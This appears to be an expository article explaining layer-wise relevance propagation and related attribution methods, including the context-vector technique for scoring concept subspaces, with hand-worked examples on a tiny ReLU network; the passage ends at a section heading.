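# Relevance scores and context vectors: explaining neural network predictions by concept

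## Attribution and layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values and returns one number for each class. A high number for "basketball" means that the network puts the picture in that class, but we cannot tell from the number which parts of the picture raised it. Attribution methods recover some of this information by dividing the output into contributions from individual pixels or from the network's internal parts. Each contribution is called the relevance of that pixel or part. A heatmap shows each pixel's relevance as a colour.

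In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) give an example of what a heatmap leaves out. They explain the score for "basketball" that VGG16, a standard image classifier, computes for one photograph. In the ordinary heatmap, red pixels are evidence for the class and blue pixels are evidence against it. When they separated this heatmap into four, the red fell on the basketball field in one, the outfits in another, the faces in a third and the ball in the fourth. The ordinary heatmap combines all of this evidence, so a reader can see where the relevant pixels lie, but not that the prediction rests on several kinds of evidence or how much each kind added.

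In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue that a heatmap shows which region of an image mattered to a prediction but not which feature the network used there. Their example is a network that estimates age from a photograph of a face. For three people of very different ages, the heatmaps all highlight the region around the eyes. Closer analysis of the network's internal parts linked the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, the middle one to the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows, and the oldest to heavy wrinkles, pronounced tear sacs and a large nose.

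A concept is a pattern that a model represents internally, such as wrinkled eyelids or a team outfit. Researchers identify a concept with part of the network's internal state, which may be a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image), or a combination of many neurons. Splitting a heatmap by concept requires a method that assigns relevance inside the network as well as to the pixels. The usual choice is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

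### A network small enough to work by hand

Neurons in a network form layers, and each layer feeds the next. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight learned in training, adds up the products, and usually adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple non-linear function to this sum, which is called the pre-activation. The most common function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations of all neurons in a layer, for one input to the network, make up the activation vector *a*.

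The last layer returns logits, the raw scores for the classes. The softmax function can turn logits into probabilities, but LRP normally starts from the logit, because the softmax mixes the evidence for one class with the evidence for all the others.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(2a₁ − a₂)

h₂ = ReLU(a₁ + a₂)

y = h₁ + 2h₂

For the activation vector *a* = (2, 1), the first hidden neuron computes 4 − 1 = 3, the second computes 2 + 1 = 3, and the output is 3 + 2 · 3 = 9. The two entries of *a* can stand for pixels or for neurons in the middle of a larger network, since the arithmetic is the same. An attribution method has to divide the 9 between a₁ and a₂.

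*Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study that applied LRP to recordings of how people walk, starts with the linear case. A linear model's output is a sum of weights times inputs plus a bias, so each input contributes its value times its weight. With the ReLU, an input's contribution also depends on the other inputs. If a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1, the sum inside h₁ is −1, so the neuron returns zero and the output is 2. On its own, a₂ therefore contributes 2. But if a₁ = 2, changing a₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 8 to 9, so a₂ contributes only 1. Every attribution method needs a convention for handling this dependence.

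Most methods share one requirement, called conservation: the relevances must add up to the output they explain (here, R₁ + R₂ = 9). The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists it as "completeness", in a slightly more general form where the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the actual input and a reference input. LRP imposes a stricter version, in which the relevances at every layer, not only the input, add up to the output.

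### Passing relevance backward

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backward through the network from the output neuron, whose relevance is set to its own value. It divides each neuron's relevance among that neuron's inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's sum on the forward pass. An input that feeds several neurons receives a share from each, and its relevance is the total of those shares. The procedure repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

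Write a_j for the activation of a lower neuron j, w_jk for the weight from j to an upper neuron k, and z_k for the pre-activation of k, including any bias. The contribution of j to k is a_j · w_jk, and the rule is

R_j = Σ_k (a_j · w_jk / z_k) · R_k

This basic version is called LRP-0, or the z-rule. In the small network, the output has relevance 9 and received 3 from h₁ and 6 from h₂, so h₁ gets relevance 3 and h₂ gets relevance 6. The neuron h₁ received 4 from a₁ and −1 from a₂, which sum to 3, so its relevance of 3 splits into 4 and −1. The neuron h₂ received 2 from a₁ and 1 from a₂, so its relevance of 6 splits into 4 and 2. The total relevance is 4 + 4 = 8 for a₁ and −1 + 2 = 1 for a₂, so R = (8, 1).

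A negative relevance means that the input lowered the result. Here a₂ lowered h₁ and raised h₂, so its final score of 1 is the sum of −1 and +2. Anyone who sees only the 1 would conclude that a₂ hardly matters. The basketball heatmap combines evidence in the same way, but across thousands of neurons.

The backward pass also yields relevances for the hidden neurons, (3, 6) in this case, without extra computation. Later methods that use concepts all start from these intermediate scores. The whole computation takes about as long as one forward and one backward pass through the network, so one can explain many predictions of a large model.

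Bach and colleagues defined LRP as any procedure that meets two constraints: the shares that leave a neuron must add up to its relevance, and a neuron's relevance must equal the sum of the shares that reach it. The proportional rule is one of many solutions. Bach and colleagues also meant LRP for more than neural networks, and several of their examples use an older type of image classifier that counts local features. The heatmaps were informative there too. Blue sky seemed to contribute to the detection of aeroplanes, and a cat detector responded falsely to wood and plaster with a texture and colour similar to fur.

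Biases break exact conservation. Give h₁ a bias of 1, so that it computes 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 and the output rises to 10. LRP-0 assigns h₁ a relevance of 4 and splits it into 4 for a₁, −1 for a₂ and 1 for the bias. The two inputs still end up with 8 and 1, which sum to 9, not 10. In general, the inputs of a neuron k with bias b_k together receive R_k · (1 − b_k / z_k), and the bias absorbs the rest. If the bias is negative and the sum z_k is positive, the inputs receive more than the neuron had. In real networks, the input relevances therefore usually sum to the output only when the biases' share is included. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading that share over the inputs afterwards, though this credits the inputs with something they did not cause.

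### The epsilon and gamma rules

The division by z_k causes trouble when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. Contributions of 4 and −3.9 sum to 0.1, and a neuron with a relevance of 1 would hand 40 to one input and −39 to the other. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as z_k so that it always moves the denominator away from zero:

R_j = Σ_k a_j · w_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

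With ε = 0.1 the two shares shrink to 20 and −19.5. However, the stabiliser absorbs relevance, much as a bias does, and if ε grows very large it absorbs everything. Setting ε = 1 in the small network gives R = (5.4, 0.675), a total of about 6.1, so nearly a third of the output is lost. The ratio between the two scores stays at 8 to 1, but only because h₁ and h₂ have the same pre-activation. Normally a large ε weakens paths through neurons with small sums more than other paths, which smooths the heatmap.

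People use the rule with very different constants. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* documents a default of one millionth, which amounts to LRP-0 with protection against division by zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which explains classifiers of tissue images, uses ε = 1 in the final classification layer, where it can noticeably change the explanation, depending on how large the pre-activations are.

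The gamma rule goes at the same cancellations from another side. It enlarges the positive weights before it computes the shares:

R_j = Σ_k a_j · (w_jk + γ · w⁺_jk) / Σ_i a_i · (w_ik + γ · w⁺_ik) · R_k

Here w⁺ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum in the denominator runs over all inputs i of neuron k. With γ = 1, every positive weight doubles. For h₁, the contributions become 8 and −1, which sum to 7, so the relevance of 3 splits into about 3.43 and −0.43. For h₂, both contributions double, so the split stays at 4 and 2. The result is R ≈ (7.43, 1.57), which again sums to 9.

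As γ grows, the negative contributions lose their influence and the scores approach (7, 2). This limit matches the 2015 paper's alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which propagates relevance only along positive contributions. The gamma rule therefore lies between that rule and LRP-0, which treats positive and negative contributions alike. It suits a user who wants to see what supports a class. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) warn against using it when the output is a physical quantity such as a temperature, because weather depends on a balance of opposing tendencies and a rule that favours one side distorts that balance. The simple gamma rule also assumes that the incoming activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. Chormai and colleagues list a generalised version for networks whose activations can be positive or negative.

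In practice, one explanation often uses different rules at different depths. The tissue study uses the epsilon rule for its classification layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below it. Sources differ on where to use the gamma rule. Julia-XAI lists it among the rules for lower layers, those nearer the pixels, and recommends epsilon for the middle layers, while Sarpong and Commey place gamma in the upper layers of deep classifiers. The tissue study is closer to Julia-XAI's arrangement because it favors positive contributions below the top layer. A description of an LRP heatmap is incomplete unless it gives the rule and constant used for each layer.

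At a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest of several activations, LRP usually gives all the relevance to that activation. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step, can be merged with the linear layer before it. Attention layers need their own rules.

### Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value

Three other attribution methods often appear alongside LRP. All three treat the network as a function f of its inputs x, but only the first takes as little computation as LRP.

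Gradient × Input multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In the small network both hidden neurons are active at a = (2, 1), so for nearby inputs the output is (2a₁ − a₂) + 2(a₁ + a₂) = 4a₁ + a₂. The slopes are 4 and 1, and the scores are 2 · 4 = 8 and 1 · 1 = 1.

Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input x′, often all zeros, and averages the slope along the straight line from x′ to x:

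R_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of gradient evaluations, typically between 10 and 100 according to Chormai and colleagues. With the reference (0, 0), both hidden neurons of the small network stay active along the whole line, so the slopes never change and the scores are again (8, 1). The scores depend on the reference, however. With (0, 1), only a₁ changes along the line, the output rises from 2 to 9, and the scores are (7, 0). Both results are valid, because the first compares the input with no input at all and the second compares it with an input that lacks only a₁.

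The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. It adds the features one at a time, records how much the output rises when feature i arrives, and averages over all orders of arrival. With d features,

R_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − 1 − |S|)! / d! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of features without i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present and the rest sit at a reference value such as zero. The small network has two orders of arrival. If a₁ comes first it adds 8, and if it comes second it adds 9 − 2 = 7, for an average of 7.5. For a₂ the two values are 2 and 1, with an average of 1.5. The Shapley scores are therefore (7.5, 1.5), which differ from (8, 1) because they take account of h₁ switching off when a₁ is absent. With d features there are 2^d sets to evaluate, and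 Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for an exact calculation at around 20 features. Beyond that one has to sample.

That LRP-0 and Gradient × Input both returned (8, 1) is no accident. In a network with ReLU neurons the two coincide, and the reason takes only a few lines. Consider relevance per unit of activation, R_j / a_j. Dividing the LRP-0 rule by a_j gives

R_j / a_j = Σ_k w_jk · (R_k / z_k)

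An active ReLU neuron returns its pre-activation, h_k = z_k, so R_k / z_k is its relevance per unit of activation. An inactive neuron has activation zero, receives no relevance and drops out of the sum. The chain rule computes slopes by the same recursion, since the slope of the output with respect to a_j is the sum, over the active neurons k, of w_jk times the slope with respect to h_k. At the output, R_y / y and ∂y/∂y both equal 1. Because the two recursions have the same starting value and the same step, they agree at every layer, so R_j = a_j · ∂y/∂a_j. For the hidden neurons of the example, the ratios are 3/3 = 1 and 6/3 = 2, which are the slopes of y with respect to h₁ and h₂.

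It follows that, in a ReLU network under LRP-0, the instability that motivated the epsilon rule is milder than the division by z_k suggests. The quotient R_k / z_k is a slope and stays finite as z_k approaches zero, because the neuron's relevance shrinks along with its sum. However, large positive and negative shares that almost cancel still make the heatmap noisy.

Gradient × Input does not conserve the output for every function. For f = x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), it gives scores of (1, 1), which sum to 2, but the output is 1. Conservation holds if scaling all inputs by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, as in any ReLU network without biases. Chormai and colleagues use this condition. Sarpong and Commey write that Gradient × Input satisfies completeness only when f is linear, which is too strict, because the small network is not linear and its scores still sum to 9.

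Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz system, a three-variable textbook model of chaotic weather, and correlated the scores that different attribution methods gave. Gradient × Input correlated at 0.95 with both the epsilon and gamma variants of LRP, and at 0.68 with the alpha-beta variant, which keeps only positive contributions. The plain gradient was nearly uncorrelated with all of these. The gamma and alpha-beta variants used their special rule in only one layer and epsilon in the rest, so the figures probably understate how much the rules differ when applied throughout a network. The network also had only three inputs, far fewer than an image classifier. Methods can disagree considerably on more ordinary tasks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between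 two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Why conservation does not settle the scores

The scores (8, 1), (7.43, 1.57), (7, 2) and (7.5, 1.5) all sum to 9, so conservation alone cannot determine which is right. Bach and colleagues recognized this at the outset and gave an example of a misleading rule that conserves relevance by distributing it in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For h₁, whose inputs contributed 4 and −1, this rule would split the relevance of 3 into 2.4 and 0.6, so a₂ would appear as evidence for h₁ despite suppressing it.

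Even rules that ignore what the network computes can pass the test. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out that one could spread the output evenly over all pixels, or assign all of it to the first pixel, for every image. Both heatmaps would be conservative and contain no negative values. Montavon and colleagues also observe that the choice among possible LRP rules had been mainly heuristic, and they set out to derive the rules in a more principled way.

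Their starting point is the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its slopes there. Suppose one can find a root point x̃, an input similar to x for which the output is zero. For a building detector it might be the same photograph with the building blurred out. To first order the output is then

f(x) ≈ Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i (x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

and each term of the sum serves as the relevance of one input. For a whole deep network this works badly. Good root points are hard to find, the search is slow, and the higher-order terms that the formula leaves out can carry much of the output. Montavon and colleagues therefore apply the expansion to one neuron at a time, where the function is simple and a root is easy to find, and they chain the results from the output down to the input. They named the procedure deep Taylor decomposition. Each way of choosing the root point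 produces a different propagation rule.

The neuron h₁, for example, has the sum 2a₁ − a₂, so every point with a₂ = 2a₁ is a root. Multiplying each component of the difference between a = (2, 1) and the root by its weight, 2 or −1, splits the neuron's relevance of 3 between the two inputs. The split depends on which root is chosen.

| Rule | Root point for h₁ | Split of h₁'s relevance | Final scores (R₁, R₂) |
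|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 4 and −1 | (8, 1) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.29, 0.57) | 3.43 and −0.43 | (7.43, 1.57) |
| Positive contributions only | (0.5, 1) | 3 and 0 | (7, 2) |
| Squared weights | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 and 0.6 | (5.4, 3.6) |

Montavon and colleagues derive the rules in the last two rows. If the inputs can take any real value, they choose the root nearest to the actual input, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. For h₁ this happens to match the misleading split above, so a derived rule can still give an unintuitive answer. The rule also fails for inputs that cannot be negative, because the nearest root for h₂ is (0.5, −0.5), which no layer of ReLU neurons can produce. For non-negative inputs, they restrict the search to roots that the layer can reach. This gives the rule that keeps only positive contributions, which the 2015 paper had proposed on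 heuristic grounds.

Pixels need a third choice, since their values lie between a minimum and a maximum. Under LRP-0 a pixel with value zero gets no relevance whatever its weight, and this is awkward if zero stands for black and the black region is part of what the network detects. The rule for pixels, which the literature writes as z^B, measures contributions relative to the lowest and highest admissible values:

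R_i = Σ_j (x_i · w_ij − l_i · w⁺_ij − h_i · w⁻_ij) / Σ_m (x_m · w_mj − l_m · w⁺_mj − h_m · w⁻_mj) · R_j

Here l_i and h_i are the lowest and highest possible values of pixel i, and w⁻ is the negative part of the weight. A black pixel can now receive relevance if making it brighter would have lowered the neuron's sum.

These rules were tested on pairs of handwritten digits. A network with 400 hidden neurons had to return 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9, and 0 otherwise. All the methods compared put most of the relevance on the correct digit. But heatmaps from squared gradients were patchy and spilled onto the empty border of the image, and a Taylor expansion of the whole network failed to account for a large fraction of the output. The neuron-by-neuron version conserved the output, and with the pixel rule its heatmap covered the digit completely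 but was somewhat blurry.

The proofs behind this result cover a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases. In deeper networks, a neuron's relevance depends on everything above it, and no simple formula for that dependence is available. Montavon and colleagues instead decompose an approximate "relevance model". The theoretical case for LRP in deep networks depends on this step, which later critics have disputed.

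## The context vector and the relevance of a subspace

To carry their decomposition through a deep network, Montavon and colleagues wrote a neuron's relevance as its activation multiplied by factors that depend mostly on the layers above. Chormai and colleagues use a product of this kind for a different purpose. They compute one such factor for every neuron in a layer, collect the factors in a vector, and use that vector to score any direction or subspace of the layer. They call it the context vector. (In attention-based translation models, "context vector" means something else, namely a weighted sum of the encoded source words.)

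Scores for single neurons are often not enough, because a network may spread its information about a concept such as outfits over many neurons that also react to other things. An activation vector a with D entries is a point in a D-dimensional space, and a fixed combination of neurons is a direction in that space. If u is a vector of length 1 that points along a direction, the dot product u · a = Σ_j u_j · a_j measures how much of that direction a contains.

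In the small network, we can describe a = (2, 1) by its two entries or by its components along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The first component is 3/√2, about 2.12, and grows with the sum of the two activations. The second is 1/√2, about 0.71, and grows with their difference. LRP divided the output of 9 between the two neurons, as 8 and 1. We now want to divide it between the sum and the difference.

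### Rotating the activations and back

Chormai and colleagues obtain this division by adding a virtual layer, which computes the components of the vector a along a new set of perpendicular directions and then rebuilds the vector from them. The rest of the network receives the same numbers as before, so the output does not change. The components are now intermediate quantities in the network, so LRP can assign relevance to them just as it does to neurons.

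The new directions are the columns of a D × D orthogonal matrix U, which means that each column has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. The columns form K blocks, U = (U₁ | … | U_K). Block U_k has d_k columns, and these span the subspace that stands for concept k. The first half of the virtual layer computes the components in each subspace,

h_k = U_kᵀ a

and the second half adds them back together:

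a′ = Σ_k U_k h_k = Σ_k U_k U_kᵀ a = a

The last step holds because UUᵀ is the identity matrix for any orthogonal U. In the VGG16 layer that Chormai and colleagues use most, D is 512, one entry per channel, and they usually divide the space into four subspaces of 128 dimensions each. The same U applies at every position in the image, and a concept's relevance for the whole image is the sum of its relevance at each position.

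Suppose LRP has worked its way down to the rebuilt activations and has given a′_j the relevance R_j. Concept k contributed h_kᵀ(U_k)_j to a′_j, where (U_k)_j is row j of the block U_k. LRP-0 passes relevance back in proportion to contributions, so

R_k = Σ_j [ h_kᵀ(U_k)_j / a′_j ] · R_j

In the small network, the sum direction contributes 1.5 to each of the two activations, while the difference direction contributes 0.5 to the first and −0.5 to the second. The first activation has relevance 8, which splits into 6 and 2. The second has relevance 1, which splits into 1.5 and −0.5. The sum direction therefore gets 7.5 and the difference direction gets 1.5.

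R_j and a′_j appear in the formula only as a ratio. Writing c_j = R_j / a_j for this ratio (a′ and a are equal) gives

R_k = h_kᵀ Σ_j (U_k)_j · c_j = (U_kᵀ a)ᵀ (U_kᵀ c)

This central formula multiplies each component of a in the subspace by the corresponding component of c and adds up the products. For a single direction u it reduces to R = (u · a)(u · c). In the example, c = (8/2, 1/1) = (4, 1), with components 5/√2 and 3/√2 along the two directions. The relevances are 3/√2 · 5/√2 = 7.5 and 1/√2 · 3/√2 = 1.5, as before.

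Using the formula does not require building the virtual layer. The context vector comes from the layers above and does not depend on U, so one LRP pass is enough to compute it. Computing the relevance of any subspace then takes only a few multiplications, which makes it practical to search many candidate subspaces for the ones that matter to a prediction.

The score R_k = aᵀ U_k U_kᵀ c also does not depend on which columns we use to describe the subspace. The matrix U_k U_kᵀ stays the same if we replace the columns of U_k with any other perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. If directions are not perpendicular to each other, the score of one can depend on which others are included.

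### Presence and response

In (u · a)(u · c), the first factor measures how strongly the input expresses the direction u, and the second measures how strongly the output responds to it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) interprets Gradient × Input the same way for single input features, saying that a feature is relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it.

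Two other inputs to the small network show that the relevance of the difference direction is zero when either factor is zero. At a = (1, 1), both hidden neurons are active, the output is 5, and c is again (4, 1). The network is as sensitive to a difference as before, but the two activations are equal, so the component along the difference direction is zero. At a = (1, 3), 2a₁ − a₂ is negative, so h₁ switches off, the output is 2(a₁ + a₂) = 8, and c = (2, 2). The input has a large component along the difference direction, −2/√2, but the network no longer responds to differences, so the relevance of the sum direction is the full 8.

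Using only one of the two factors answers a different question. For a network that detects cars, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* distinguishes what would make an image more or less of a car from what makes it a car in the first place. The response alone addresses only what would make it more or less of a car. Principal component analysis uses only the activations a, looking for the directions along which they are largest or vary most. Chormai and colleagues object that such methods can pick directions to which the model is mostly invariant.

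Reversing a direction does not change its relevance, since u · a and u · c both change sign. A score of 1.5 for the difference direction therefore does not show whether a₁ or a₂ was larger, but the sign of u · a does. Relevance is negative if u · a and u · c have opposite signs, which means that the input's component along this direction lowers the output.

### Conservation and sign

Chormai and colleagues prove two properties of the formula. The first is conservation. Summing over all K subspaces gives

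Σ_k R_k = aᵀ (Σ_k U_k U_kᵀ) c = aᵀ c = Σ_j a_j · c_j = Σ_j R_j

The proof assumes only that U is orthogonal. A random rotation conserves relevance just as well as one whose subspaces match recognisable concepts, so conservation is not evidence that a set of subspaces is meaningful.

The formula also doesn't recover relevance lost in the layers above. In the small network, the epsilon rule with ε = 1 left the neurons with relevances of 5.4 and 0.675, so c = (2.7, 0.675). The two directions then receive about 5.06 and 1.01, which again add up to less than 9.

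The second property concerns signs. If c = ξa for some number ξ ≥ 0, then

R_k = ξ (U_kᵀ a)ᵀ (U_kᵀ a) = ξ ‖U_kᵀ a‖² ≥ 0

In this case the network responds in exactly the direction of the activation vector, so no part of that vector reduces the output, and no choice of subspaces can produce negative evidence.

The condition is strict. In the small network, a and c are only about 12.5 degrees apart, and both neurons have positive relevance. Yet the direction (1, −3)/√10 has relevance (−1)(1)/10 = −0.1, and the perpendicular direction (3, 1)/√10 has relevance (7)(13)/10 = 9.1, which is more than the whole output. In general, the lowest relevance that any single direction can have is (a · c − ‖a‖‖c‖)/2, where ‖a‖ is the length of a. This is negative unless c is a non-negative multiple of a. A negative score for a subspace may therefore come from how the space was divided, even when no individual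 neuron has negative relevance.

### The context vector under each attribution method

Other attribution methods lead to the same formula with a different c. For Gradient × Input, the derivation is one application of the chain rule. The output depends on h_k only through the rebuilt activations, so its gradient with respect to h_k is U_kᵀ times its gradient with respect to a′. Multiplying by h_k gives

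R_k = (U_kᵀ a)ᵀ (U_kᵀ c), with c = ∂y/∂a′

For active neurons in a ReLU network, this is the same c as under LRP-0.

Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives the same expression, except that c_j is the average of ∂y/∂a′_j along the straight path from the zero vector to the actual activations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out that in a ReLU network without biases the gradient is constant along this path, so the average equals the gradient at the input.

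With biases, the averaged gradient and the plain gradient differ. Suppose h₁ has a bias of −1, so that the output at (2, 1) is 2 + 6 = 8. h₁ is off for the first third of the path, where the gradient is (2, 2), and on for the rest, where the gradient is (4, 1). The average is c ≈ (3.33, 1.33), and the relevances sum to 8, as they should. The plain gradient is still (4, 1), which gives a total of 9. Averaging takes more computation, and Chormai and colleagues use 100 steps along the path when they attribute to activations, compared with 10 for pixels.

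The gamma rule has a context vector that one can compute layer by layer:

c_j = Σ_k (w_jk + γ · w⁺_jk) · h_k / [ Σ_i a_i · (w_ik + γ · w⁺_ik) ] · c_k

The fraction scales the enlarged weights down, so a neuron's contributions again add up to its activation. With γ = 1, the weights into h₁ become 4 and −1, and the scaling factor is 3/7. The weights into h₂ become 2 and 2, and the scaling factor is 3/6. Since h₁ and h₂ have context values of 1 and 2, this gives c ≈ (3.71, 1.57).

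Shapley values do not fit the formula, because the matrix U does not factor out of the sum over sets of players. Chormai and colleagues therefore compute Shapley values for the neurons and then apply LRP-0 to the virtual layer alone, which amounts to setting c_j = R_j / a_j.

In the small network, this approximation changes the scores. The neurons have Shapley values 7.5 and 1.5, so c = (3.75, 1.5), and the formula assigns 7.875 to the sum direction and 1.125 to the difference direction. We can also calculate exact Shapley values by treating the two directions as the players. With only the sum direction present, the activations are (1.5, 1.5) and the output is 7.5. With only the difference direction, they are (0.5, −0.5) and the output is 1.5. With both, the output is 9, the sum of the two, so the order in which they are added makes no difference and the exact Shapley values are 7.5 and 1.5.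 The formula therefore gives the sum direction 0.375 too much and the difference direction 0.375 too little. However, the exact calculation must be repeated for every new U, and it feeds the network a negative activation that no ReLU layer can produce.

For convolutional networks, Chormai and colleagues simplify further by treating all the activations in a channel as one player. They divide the channel's Shapley value by the sum of its activations and use the result as the context value at every position in that channel. The resulting c can vary only between channels, so it cannot show that the model uses a channel differently in different parts of the image.

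| Method, at a = (2, 1) | Context vector | Relevance of (1, 1)/√2 | Relevance of (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients from zero | (4, 1) | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | (3.71, 1.57) | 7.93 | 1.07 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | (3.5, 2) | 8.25 | 0.75 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | (2.7, 0.675) | 5.06 | 1.01 |
| Shapley values of the neurons, then LRP-0 | (3.75, 1.5) | 7.875 | 1.125 |

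The second and third rows have the same cause. The network responds to the difference between a₁ and a₂ partly because a₂ suppresses h₁. A rule that discounts suppression makes the two entries of c more equal, which moves relevance from the difference direction to the sum direction.

### What the context vector depends on

The context vector c is specific to one input, one explained output and one propagation rule, so it is not a fixed description of how the model uses a layer.

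For positive activations, LRP-0 gives the small network c = (4, 1) where a₂ < 2a₁ and c = (2, 2) where a₂ > 2a₁. The output changes continuously across the line a₂ = 2a₁, but the context vector jumps. Near (1, 2), the neuron relevances are about (4, 2) on the first side of the line and (2, 4) on the other. The gamma rule avoids this jump because h₁'s share of c shrinks to zero as its activation does. With the gamma rule, however, c also varies within a region where the network is exactly linear. For example, reducing a₂ from 1 to 0.5 at a₁ = 2 leaves the LRP-0 vector unchanged but moves the gamma vector from (3.71, 1.57) to about (3.87, 1.53).

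The relevance of a subspace also depends on which output is explained. We can add a second class to the small network with the logit y₂ = 3h₁, which is also 9 at a = (2, 1). The activations are the same, but the context vector for this class is (6, −3), so the sum and difference directions have relevance 4.5 each, compared with 7.5 and 1.5 for the first class.

One can also explain the evidence for one class relative to the alternatives. With two classes, the logarithm of the odds is the difference between the logits, here 9 − 9 = 0. Subtracting the context vectors in the same way gives (4, 1) − (6, −3) = (−2, 4). The sum direction now has relevance 3 and the difference direction −3, so the sum is evidence for the first class and the difference for the second, even though both raise the first logit. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* shows the same effect in a photograph that contains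 a passenger car and a locomotive. Both objects contributed positively to the raw score for "passenger car", but the locomotive contributed negatively to the log-odds because it is evidence for a competing class.

A worse problem arises when one uses the positive-contributions rule in every layer, as Sixt and Landgraf (2022) describe in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Each backward step multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and the product of many such matrices quickly approaches rank one. Whatever vector enters at the top, the result at the bottom therefore points in nearly the same direction and differs only in length. Earlier work by Sixt and others had found heatmaps that stayed the same after they randomised the last layer's parameters. With this rule, a context vector c many layers down would hardly depend on the class being explained, and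 would no longer measure the model's response to that class.

Sixt and Landgraf report that heatmaps depend on the class when LRP-0 is used in the fully connected layers and the positive rule in the convolutional ones, but that the pattern within the convolutional layers remains fixed and the upper layers only scale it region by region. A milder version of the problem can occur elsewhere, since Sarpong and Commey note that some LRP rules give relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output. In that case, c records a response that the model does not have.

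The main VGG16 experiments by Chormai and colleagues largely avoid this difficulty. They set γ to 0.5 in the first two convolutional blocks, 0.25 in the third, 0.1 in the fourth, and zero in the fifth block and the classification layers. Their subspaces lie at the end of the fourth block, so the context vector c has passed only through layers with γ = 0. Pooling layers aside, c is therefore the ordinary gradient for all active neurons, and the positive bias of the gamma rule enters only when relevance is propagated from the subspaces to the pixels.

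### Inactive neurons and small activations

The ratio R_j / a_j is undefined when a_j is zero, so Chormai and colleagues require that an inactive neuron have no relevance, and they set its c_j to zero. The standard LRP rules for hidden layers meet this requirement because each share contains a_j as a factor. The squared-weights rule violates it. At a = (0, 1), the small network returns 2, all of it through h₂, and the rule would give each input a relevance of 1, but no c₁ satisfies 0 · c₁ = 1. The pixel rule z^B also gives relevance to black pixels, by design. Both rules are for the input layer, so they don't usually cause problems at the deeper layers where people look for concepts.

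Setting c_j to zero is less innocent than it looks. At a = (0, 1), the gradient of the small network is (2, 2), while the definition by ratio gives c = (0, 2). Neuron by neuron, the two agree that the relevances are (0, 2). For directions, they disagree:

| At a = (0, 1) | Relevance of (1, 1)/√2 | Relevance of (1, −1)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| c = (2, 2), the gradient | 2 | 0 |
| c = (0, 2), zero for inactive neurons | 1 | 1 |

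The gradient and ratio versions differ because an activation of zero can be the sum of two components that cancel. Here the sum direction contributes 0.5 to a₁ and the difference direction contributes −0.5. The gradient version assigns relevance to both contributions, and the ratio version drops them. The gradient version describes the network better, because near this input the network computes 2(a₁ + a₂), which does not depend on the difference. The equivalence of LRP-0 and Gradient × Input therefore holds for neurons but not necessarily for subspaces, and a layer may have many zero activations after a ReLU.

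*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* contains an implementation of ordinary LRP that yields the context vector without dividing by a_j. It computes s_k = R_k / z_k for each upper neuron k, passes these values back through the weights to obtain c_j = Σ_k w_jk · s_k, and then multiplies by a_j to get the relevance. (The original version keeps only the positive weights.) The context vector is the intermediate result c, which has a value for inactive neurons too. In the example, s = (0, 2) and c = (2, 2), which matches the gradient.

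This order of operations also helps when activations are small but not zero. Under LRP-0 the exact ratio stays finite, but dividing by a small a_j magnifies any error in R_j. If a_j is 0.001, an error of 0.001 in R_j changes c_j by 1. Rounding rarely produces errors that large, but a Shapley estimate from a limited number of random orders can, and with Shapley estimates the division is unavoidable. The error has almost no effect on the neuron's own relevance, but it can greatly change the relevance of a subspace, because a subspace may contribute much more to a_j than a_j's total value, with other subspaces cancelling the excess. Summing over a whole channel makes the denominator larger if all activations are non-negative, but if they take both signs, the sum can be close to zero.

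### The earlier relevance model

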